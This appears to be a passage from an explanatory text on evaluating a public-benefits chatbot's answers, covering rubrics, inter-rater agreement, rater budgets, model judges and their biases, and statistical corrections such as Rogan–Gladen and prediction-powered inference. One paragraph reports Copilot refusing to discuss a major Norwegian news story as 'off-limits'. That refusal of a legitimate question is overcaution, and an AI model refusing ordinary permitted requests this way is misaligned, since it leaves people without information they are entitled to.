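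| Does the answer apply this state's rules? | "The state limit is $2,400" | Correct figures for the state next door |
| Does it include the caveat she needs? | "Apply soon, because the money can run out" | No mention that eligible households can miss out |
| Can she read it? | Short sentences, with the next step first | "Countable income" with no explanation |
| Does it refer her to a person only if her case needs one? | A plain yes and a link to the form | "Ask your local office" |

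An accuracy check would pass the neighbouring state's figures, since they are true of that state. A response can fail the referral question by referring someone unnecessarily or by not referring someone who needs help. The mother's case is simple, so sending her to an office wastes her time, but a parent with shared custody may need a caseworker.

The checker also needs to know something about the asker, such as how well they read. Logs rarely record this, so the auditor has to set one standard for all residents or accept that checkers will guess. The auditor must also decide how to combine the four questions. If a chatbot passes each one 90% of the time and the failures are independent, only about 66% of its answers pass all four.

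### General rubrics and rubrics for one prompt

An auditor could ask the same four questions about every answer in a sample or write new ones for each prompt. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of the difference in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. A general criterion might require an answer to include all relevant clinical facts, so the checker has to know what those facts are. A criterion for one prompt might require guidance on the dose of acetaminophen for a user who weighs 50 kg, and a checker can look for that without medical training.

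HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics to thousands of medical conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), so an answer can lose credit for doing something harmful. A similar rubric for the heating grant might give 5 points for a clear verdict and 3 for the warning about money, and deduct 4 for unexplained legal terms. An answer with a clear verdict, no warning and one unexplained legal term would earn 1 point out of 8. Without the penalty it would earn 5, so the score depends on the points assigned as well as the criteria chosen.

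Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time. It makes sense for a fixed list of questions that an auditor will reuse for years, but hardly for 400 answers drawn from a log. HealthBench also has a less time-consuming alternative, 34 criteria that each apply to many conversations.

Language models can also write rubrics, but the results so far are poor. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by a Gemini model, while guessing would have scored 50%.

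To test whether model-written rubrics measure what doctors care about, Skalnes and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra answer 105 HealthBench questions and then edit each answer as little as possible until it passed every criterion in a model-written rubric. If that rubric measured what doctors care about, the edited answer should also have scored higher on the doctors' rubric. Scores on the doctors' rubric did not improve with rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, and improved only slightly with rubrics from Claude Opus 5. However, edits that made answers fail the model-written rubrics also substantially lowered their scores on the doctors' rubric.

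An operator could therefore use a model-written rubric to detect updates that make answers worse, but should not expect to improve answers by revising them to meet its criteria. The rubric is possibly better at detecting decline because an answer rewritten to fail every item on any sensible list will also be bad in most other ways. A model judge did all the scoring and only one model supplied the answers, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

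### Tone, over-confidence and refusal

The most detailed public list of ways an answer can be unsuitable comes from journalism. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sorts the faults found in a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), in which 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. Most of the categories concern accuracy and sources, but a section on "operational issues" covers how an assistant treats the person asking.

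*Inappropriate tone* includes telling users that they are confused. When a user asked why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and listed possible reasons for the user's confusion, including science fiction films. Two astronauts had in fact been stuck there for months. *Over-confident tone* means expressing more certainty than the available facts support, so a checker cannot label it from the wording alone. For example, "You qualify" is over-confident if the chatbot did not have the household's income, even if the household does qualify.

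The toolkit also has a category for refusals to answer legitimate questions. For example, Copilot declined to discuss one of Norway's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, because the topic was "off-limits". Another category covers answers in the wrong language, such as a Bulgarian reply to a question in Ukrainian. There is also a category for breaches of journalistic ethics. In one case, ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case. Even if the name was correct, the answer was unsuitable for Norway, where news outlets generally withheld the name because of the victim's age.

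One answer can belong to several categories. Gemini's reply about the astronauts was both false and condescending, so an auditor who adds up the failure rates for each category will count some answers twice. The toolkit bases its list on faults that evaluators had already found, and describes it as neither exhaustive nor definitive. A benefits office would need to add its own categories, such as needless referral.

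### Measuring agreement between checkers

The auditor tests a rubric by having two or more people label the same answers independently. *Percentage agreement* is the share of answers they label the same way. It can be high by chance, because two people who each pass 93% of answers at random will agree on 87% of them.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

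where chance agreement is what the two checkers would reach if each handed out labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two checkers and a pass-or-fail label, the two statistics are nearly the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, recommends alpha for messier data because it allows any number of checkers and copes with missing labels. On a scale of 1 to 5, it can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

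Suppose two checkers label 100 of the benefits chatbot's answers for readability. The table compares two possible sets of results.

| | Half of the answers pass | Nearly all answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkers pass it | 45 | 88 |
| Both checkers fail it | 45 | 2 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
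| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The low kappa in the second column reflects a real problem, although it is sometimes dismissed as a quirk of the formula. At least one checker failed each of 12 answers, but the checkers agreed on only two of these. Anyone who used these labels to find unreadable answers would get a very different list from each checker. Kappa is also unstable here because it depends on so few answers. If the checkers had agreed to fail three more of the disputed answers, it would have risen to about 0.55. The auditor can get a firmer estimate by including extra answers that look likely to fail, and by reporting agreement on passes and fails separately.

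*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of the shared criteria. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two graders. Two graders who each passed 77% of answers would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.36. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on whether an answer sought enough context from the user. It was 26% for emergency referrals and 19% for hedging. The benefits rubric's questions about referrals and caveats require similar judgements.

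Labels can be wrong even when judges agree closely. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that reliability statistics detect only random error, so judges who share a bias can agree perfectly. For example, two caseworkers who read regulations all day might both approve an answer that the mother cannot follow.

### Disagreement as noise and as difference

Suppose 100 residents read one of the chatbot's answers, and 80 find its tone respectful while 20 find it condescending. On one view, the 20 labels are noise. People misread questions, get tired and apply criteria unevenly, so the auditor should collect several labels and take the majority. On another view, the 20 may have a good reason to object, perhaps because they have lived on benefits. A majority vote would then pass the answer and discard the objections of the people the service is meant to help.

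If 20 of 100 people object to an answer, the labels on that answer alone cannot show whether the objections are random or reflect a difference between groups. To find out, the auditor would have to show the same 100 people several such answers, for example ten. If the objections are random, almost 90 of the 100 people will object at least once. If they reflect a difference between groups, the same 20 people will object every time.

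In DICES, a 2023 dataset, a deliberately diverse group of 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations for safety. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the rare datasets in which every rater labelled every item. Most test sets have three to five labels per item, and their creators often publish only the majority verdict, which makes later comparison between groups of raters impossible. D3code, a 2024 dataset, contains offensiveness labels from 4,309 people in 21 countries.

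The HealthBench results lend some support to the noise view. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, so hardly any of the disagreement came from some doctors being stricter than others. The criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion accounted for much of it. But this remainder also includes any lasting differences of opinion about particular cases, and the same physicians would have to label the same cases again to separate those differences from momentary slips.

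Some of the disagreement was avoidable. The odds that physicians would disagree were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased as when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians apparently found it harder to agree on how a model should respond to a patient who had left out an important fact than on how it should handle an open medical question. Giving checkers more information about the asker should therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variance.

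The two views may be right about different labels. Physicians share a training and were applying written criteria, whereas people from 21 countries have no common standard of offensiveness. The rubric itself may also permit more than one verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, note that a single rater may consider several ratings reasonable, which a forced choice conceals. An auditor could let checkers mark both "pass" and "fail" as defensible and count those answers separately.

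An auditor who reports results by group needs enough raters from each group. If a fifth of the rater pool has lived on benefits and the auditor assigns five raters to each answer at random, about a third of the answers will have no rater with that experience.

### More answers or more raters

An auditor who can collect 400 labels could have one person label each of 400 answers or five people label each of 80. Labelling 400 answers estimates the overall pass rate more precisely, just as asking new questions is usually better than repeating old ones. If 80% of all labels are passes and half of the variance is between answers, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points with 400 answers and 3.5 points with 80.

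One label per answer is still a poor choice for some purposes, because it does not measure disagreement or how often an answer would win a majority vote. If every answer would satisfy exactly 80% of residents, single labels give a pass rate of 80%, while a majority vote among many residents gives 100%. A reasonable compromise is to label 320 answers once and have a second person label a random 80 of them.

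Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulation to study the choice between rating more items and using more raters per item. They fitted a statistical model to existing datasets and used it to simulate ratings by people and by two models that rate text. One model's ratings followed the same pattern as people's, and the other's included random noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of human labels that could show which model was better, and for the best number of raters per item within that total.

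| Dataset | Comparing majority verdicts | Comparing the full spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| DICES | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |
| D3code | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) finds that even five to ten raters per item are too few for many common measures.

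These results are easy to over-apply. The right-hand column implies tests of six to eight items, which is too few to represent a month of benefits questions. So few were enough in the simulation because it made the worse model slightly worse on every item, whereas a real chatbot may fail badly on one topic and do well on the rest. The simulated models were also raters, so the study is more relevant to checking a model judge against people than to estimating how often a chatbot's answers are suitable. The best design also depended on the statistic. With 500 labels on DICES, 80 raters per item gave the strongest evidence in a significance test, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval.

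*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) recommends the opposite for a different task, predicting how a panel of people would label emotions in dialogue. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. A second extra label on the same item improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

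All these calculations become too optimistic if a few raters do most of the labelling, because a lenient rater then affects many labels. In their later study, Pandita, Welty and colleagues used the Toxicity data, in which the same people labelled whole batches of 20 comments. When they took the batches into account, the number of labels needed to compare majority verdicts rose from 500 to 2,500. An auditor can limit the problem by assigning answers to checkers at random and recording who labelled what.

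### Generalizability theory

A checker's leniency is one of several influences on a score. *Generalizability theory*, which came out of educational testing, divides the variance of scores among all these influences at once. Each influence, such as the item, rater, prompt or run, is called a *facet*. The auditor collects scores under many combinations of facets, estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and uses these estimates to decide where more data would help most.

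Kishore's tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (November 2026) applies this to model judges. In its example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time for an assignment, and three models score the requests for appropriateness from 0 to 5. Each model scores every request five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, which makes 7,200 scores. The data are simulated using variances Kishore chose in advance, so the results show how the method works and are not evidence about any real model.

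The median Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs of the same prompt was .93, which looks excellent. Most studies would check only this agreement between runs, but the variance estimates reveal variation that it misses.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between the requests | 1.089 |
| Models rank the requests differently | 0.154 |
| Prompt wordings rank the requests differently | 0.052 |
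| Particular pairings of model and wording rank them differently | 0.072 |
| Differences between runs, and unexplained error | 0.108 |

These add up to 1.475. A model that scores certain requests higher will do so on every run, so a comparison between runs counts the first four rows as real differences, which gives 1.367/1.475, or .93. But an auditor who could just as well have chosen another model or wording should count only the first row, which gives a *generalizability coefficient* of 1.089/1.475, or .74. This falls to .67 if the exact level of the scores matters as well as their order, because some models and wordings produced lower scores than others.

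The same figures can be used to predict how well other designs would do. Running one model with one wording five times would raise the coefficient only from .74 to .78. Two models with two wordings would reach .88 with just four scores per request. Three models with four wordings would reach .93, and running each combination five times, for 60 scores per request, would add only .01.

The method cannot detect a bias that all the models share. Kishore built in a preference for long requests, worth 0.23 points for every 9.5 extra words. The models' average scores still correlated at .88 with those of three simulated human raters, which is good agreement by the usual standards. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each request. An auditor of the benefits chatbot could run the same check on its answers, since a judge that rewards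 length would favour the three screens of regulation that the mother cannot use.

### Testing with people in realistic settings

Checkers who read transcripts have to imagine what the asker needed. NIST's ARIA programme also has people use a system and give their own verdict. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the programme's pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan a meal or plan a trip.

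Each application went through three kinds of test. In *model testing*, NIST entered a fixed list of prompts. For the meal planner, these asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then for the same meal for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for a budget under $50. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people chatted with the application about their own tastes and dietary needs until they felt they had what they wanted. They then rated the information on seven-point scales, such as "hard to understand" to "easy to understand", and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

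Seven trained annotators separately labelled 508 of the conversations. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. In field testing, the annotators gave one meal planner 3.6 and its users gave it 2.0. The annotators also gave 3.6 to an application that discussed television, but its users gave it 5.0. The two groups answered different questions, so the gaps only partly reflect disagreement, but an audit that relied on annotators alone would have missed how dissatisfied the television users were. Users also miss errors, since someone who rates travel advice as accurate, for example, has usually not checked the timetable.

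In all three examples, the overall score is the worst score from the three kinds of test. The meal planner's overall score was therefore 6.3, its score on the fixed list of eight prompts, although it scored 3.4 in red teaming and 2.8 in field testing. The average would have been 4.2. Taking the worst score is a cautious rule for finding risks, but it hides that this application did best when real people used it for their own purposes.

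## Model judges and how to correct their errors

A caseworker who spends five minutes on each answer can check only a small part of the benefits chatbot's 100,000 monthly answers. A *model judge*, a language model that labels another model's answers, can label them all. But it makes mistakes, so the share of answers it accepts usually differs from the share that are correct. An auditor can correct for this by having people label some of the same answers, but some corrections need more human labels than direct checking would.

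### What a model judge does

For each answer, the auditor sends the judge a prompt with the user's question, the chatbot's answer, the rubric and, ideally, the correct answer or the rule that applies. The judge returns a label, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. In *direct grading*, the judge labels one answer at a time, which is what an auditor needs to estimate an error rate. In *pairwise comparison*, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use pairwise comparison to rank models, and most of the bias measurements below come from it.

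Developers usually justify a judge by how often it agrees with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges to test this practice. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled by human experts, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but part of it probably arises because the 85% excludes comparisons that the experts called ties, while kappa seems to include them.

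A judge's rank on one test was also a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct answer. An operator therefore has to test a judge on benefits answers before using it to assess them.

### Position, length and self-preference

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. To measure it, Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. GPT-5.4, a newer model, still had a difference of 8.3 points. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and average the verdicts.

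Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer would give the same verdict every time. The two most biased judges in the study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts.

The evidence is mixed on whether model judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer had been padded with filler or truncated. Most of the judges favoured longer answers overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so they differed mainly in whether they also favoured padding.

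Removing the effect of length by formula can make a judge worse, because longer answers are sometimes better. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), human scores for a set of news summaries rose with length. Correcting the judge for length lowered the share of the best summaries it identified from 0.52 to 0.43. Checking the judge's labels against human labels for answers of different lengths, as in Kishore's tutorial, is safer.

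*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found it in every judge it tested on medical questions, but the size of the effect depended on the measure. A GPT model called Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors' answers, yet scored them 0.75 points lower than other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. Neither figure measures bias well, because good answers deserve high ranks and a strict judge gives everyone low scores. The study's main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give that answer. On this measure, the two GPT judges favoured their own answers most.

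A judge can also seem to prefer its own answers when questions are hard, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours a similarly capable model's wrong answers to the same questions. Only the excess counts as self-preference. An auditor can reduce the risk of self-preference by choosing a judge from a different company than the chatbot's model.

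### Changes between runs

A judge can change its verdict between runs, even at temperature zero. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Rerunning the judge with nothing changed moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but changed the verdict (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the prompts. Most of these changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the verdict moved towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49.

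The unstable verdicts were mostly close calls. The outcome changed on a rerun for about 43% of the prompts that had been exact ties, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, the judge became more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Only 5.6% of outcomes changed between runs, but the judge declared ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%, and the overall score fell by four points.

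Other judges were more consistent across repeat runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 prompts and got the same verdict all ten times on 80% of them, and the overall winner never changed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also found that repeat runs changed average scores only slightly, but by about as much as the typical difference between neighbouring models in its ranking.

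An auditor who wants only an overall error rate can usually tolerate random changes in a judge's verdicts, since they largely average out and the corrections below allow for the rest. The changes matter more when someone acts on a single verdict, for example by writing to a resident who received a wrong answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs. For the benefits chatbot, having a caseworker read the answer would probably make more sense than repeated runs.

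### Sensitivity and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe how a judge's errors affect an estimate of accuracy. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of right answers it accepts. Its *false-positive rate*, a, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If θ (theta) is the chatbot's true accuracy, then right answers that the judge accepts make up s·θ of all answers, and wrong answers that it accepts make up a·(1 − θ). The observed acceptance rate is therefore

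q = s·θ + a·(1 − θ)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows the results when this judge labels 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots.

| | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 855 of 900 | 570 of 600 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 100 | 120 of 400 |
| Observed acceptance rate | 88.5% | 69% |

The acceptance rate slightly understates the better chatbot's accuracy and greatly overstates the weaker one's. The 30-point gap between them shrinks to 19.5 points because each extra point of true accuracy raises the acceptance rate by only s − a, or 0.65 points. The judge's two kinds of error cancel only when the true accuracy is about 86%.

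Solving the equation for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (q − a) / (s − a)

For the two chatbots, this gives (88.5 − 30)/65 = 90% and (69 − 30)/65 = 60%. If s and a are equal, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

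A judge's overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything will be correct 90% of the time. Choi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 was correct 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of them right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

### The cost of estimating the judge's errors

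In practice, an auditor has to estimate s and a from a *calibration set*, a group of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. If people find n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones in the calibration set, and the judge labels M other answers, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/M + θ²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²·a(1 − a)/n₀] / (s − a)²

Having the judge label more answers reduces only the first term. Dividing by (s − a)² makes all three terms larger, and more than doubles them for the judge above.

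Suppose caseworkers label a random sample of 400 of the benefits chatbot's answers and find 360 right and 40 wrong, and the judge labels the rest of the month's 100,000 answers. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.95 percentage points. The caseworkers' labels alone give an estimate of 90% with a standard error of 1.5 points, so the auditor would have had a more precise estimate without the judge.

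*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in s and a. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the judge's raw acceptance rate almost never did, except at the few accuracy levels where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

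The same researchers introduced an *adaptive calibration* method, first released in November 2025, that chooses how many right and wrong answers to put in the calibration set. The auditor starts with a pilot of, say, ten right and ten wrong answers to get rough values of s and a. The best ratio of wrong to right answers is then approximately

(1/q − 1) × √(a / (1 − s))

For the benefits chatbot, this ratio is 0.32, which means 97 wrong and 303 right answers in a set of 400. The standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 points for an equal split.

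Finding 97 wrong answers is difficult. If one answer in ten is wrong, caseworkers would have to check about 970 random answers, and those labels alone would be enough to estimate the accuracy with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. Checking only the answers that the judge rejected would be faster, but it would miss every wrong answer that the judge accepted, so the estimate of a would be zero. Adaptive calibration is more useful when an auditor already has human-labelled answers.

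Lee and colleagues also extend the correction to rubrics with more than two labels, such as true, false and unverifiable. The auditor must then estimate how often the judge confuses each label with each of the others, which requires enough human-labelled examples for each label.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average directly. The auditor takes the judge's acceptance rate for all the answers, then adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the calibration set. In the example, the caseworkers accept 360 of the 400 answers and the judge accepts 354, so the correction is 6/400, or 1.5 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's rate of 88.5% for all the answers gives 90%.

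This method is better than direct checking only if the judge's disagreements with people vary less than the human labels do. For a chatbot with 90% accuracy, that means the judge can disagree with people on up to about 9% of answers. The judge in the example disagrees on 7.5%.

A tuned version, PPI++, gives a weaker judge less weight. For labels with two values, it amounts to splitting the answers by the judge's verdict and using human labels to estimate each group's accuracy. In the example, people find that 96.6% of the accepted answers and 39.1% of the rejected ones are right. Weighting these by the groups' shares of all answers, 88.5% and 11.5%, again gives 90%.

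The table compares the standard errors of the methods with 400 random human labels, 100,000 judged answers and the same judge.

| Method | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.50 points | 2.45 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.95 points | 2.59 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.37 points | 1.89 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 1.19 points | 1.78 points |

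Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the ranking of the three corrections holds whenever the calibration set is a random sample of the audited answers and both samples are large. Under these conditions, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and its tuned version is at least as precise as either. The differences are greatest for weak judges. In simulations with a judge that was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned method.

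An auditor can also stratify the sample by the judge's verdicts before caseworkers label anything. With Neyman allocation, the caseworkers would label about 296 accepted answers and 104 rejected ones. They would find about 73 wrong answers instead of 40, and the standard error would fall to 1.08 points.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the calibration set comes from a different population than the answers being audited. Suppose caseworkers labelled the 400 answers in March, when the chatbot's accuracy was 90%, and an update in April lowers it to 60%. The judge now accepts 69% of answers. Adding March's correction of 1.5 points gives 70.5%, and the tuned version gives 79% because it relies partly on March's human labels. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 60%, provided the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate have not changed.

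### How much human work a judge saves

Choi and colleagues tested whether real judges reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two tests. For each pair, they compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with direct checking of a simple random sample. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes questions about images.

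The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, where direct checking needed 1.45 times as many human labels as the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 was one of the poor pairs, because the correction needed about four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was also a poor judge on MMMU-Pro, where it accepted 84% of right answers but also 40% of wrong ones.

This comparison favoured the judges because Choi and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of judged answers and a free choice of right and wrong answers for calibration. When they added the cost of running the judge, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

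Lee and colleagues found something similar with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction did not beat human labels alone with any of the judges, but it did with GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval, an easier test. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to be correct more than 85% of the time before the correction can reduce the number of human labels needed.

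Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, is more optimistic. In her two-stage design, the judge rates every answer and people rate a random subset. The estimator uses the judge's ratings to predict the missing human ratings, then corrects the predictions using the human ratings collected. The number of human ratings saved depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 judged answers, 65 human ratings give the same precision as 200 would alone. Having the judge rate more answers could reduce the 65 to no fewer than 60 (200 × (1 − 0.70)).

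Kim also considers judges that predict human ratings well on some dimensions and poorly on others. This often happens, and she cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. An auditor should collect more human ratings on the dimensions where the judge is weak. In Kim's example, the judge has an R² of 0.8 on half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other half. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 94 ratings, 33 in the first half and 61 in the second.

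Most of that saving comes from using the judge rather than from dividing the human ratings unevenly. By Kim's formula, an even division would take about 101 ratings, only seven more than the uneven one. The extra saving from uneven division reached 12.9% in her most favourable case, where the judge was very good on one part and nearly useless on the other, but was barely 2% when the judge's performance on the two parts was closer.

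Kim reaches a different conclusion from Choi and colleagues mainly because their methods use human labels differently. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses them only to measure the judge's error rates. It makes no direct use of the finding that 90% of a random sample was right, which is already a good estimate of the chatbot's accuracy. Kim's estimator starts with that estimate and uses the judge to improve it, as prediction-powered inference does. The judge in the benefits example would fail Choi and colleagues' test, since direct checking would need only 0.65 times as many labels as the corrected judge. But its R² is 0.37, so under Kim's design about 251 human labels would give an estimate as precise as 400 human labels alone.

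The second reason is that Choi and colleagues measured real judges, while Kim chose her R² values to illustrate the design. An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach. If a chatbot is 90% accurate, a judge could reach it by, for example, accepting 98% of the right answers and only 12% of the wrong ones.

Model judges can predict human judgments poorly. Chen and colleagues used two GPT judges to predict people's votes in Chatbot Arena comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Their reported error rates imply an R² between about 0.02 and 0.22. With 41 to 49 human votes for calibration, the tuned method gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. But the human votes alone would have given narrower intervals, about 24 to 26 points by the ordinary formula, so these judges apparently saved no human work.

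### When the judge's error rates shift

A calibration set from one model can give misleading results when an auditor applies it to another. Suppose the operator measures s and a on the old version of the benefits chatbot, and a new version is equally accurate but makes its wrong answers more convincing. The judge now accepts 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%, which raises its acceptance rate from 88.5% to 90.5%. If the auditor corrects this rate with the old values of s and a, the accuracy estimate rises from 90% to 93%, although the chatbot's accuracy has not changed.

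In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much worse case in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, each labelled both models' answers.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
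| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With a shared calibration set, the correction increased the error in the comparison, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For Mistral Large, s − a was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the difference.

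Fiedler recommends reporting s − a for each model, with an interval, and not sharing calibration data between models whose values clearly differ. This check can miss smaller shifts. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in s − a included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero, when the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points.

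A judge's error rates can also vary between topics and languages. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of the benefits chatbot's wrong answers overall but 60% of those in Spanish, and accepts 95% of right answers both overall and in Spanish. If the chatbot's true accuracy in Spanish is 80%, the judge accepts 88% of its Spanish answers. Correcting this figure with the overall error rates gives an estimate of 89%, so the Spanish service looks almost as good as the rest. A random calibration set gives the right accuracy estimate for the whole service but not for every group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a stratified correction for judges with uneven performance, but each group needs its own human labels or credible limits on the judge's error rates.

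### When the human labels are wrong

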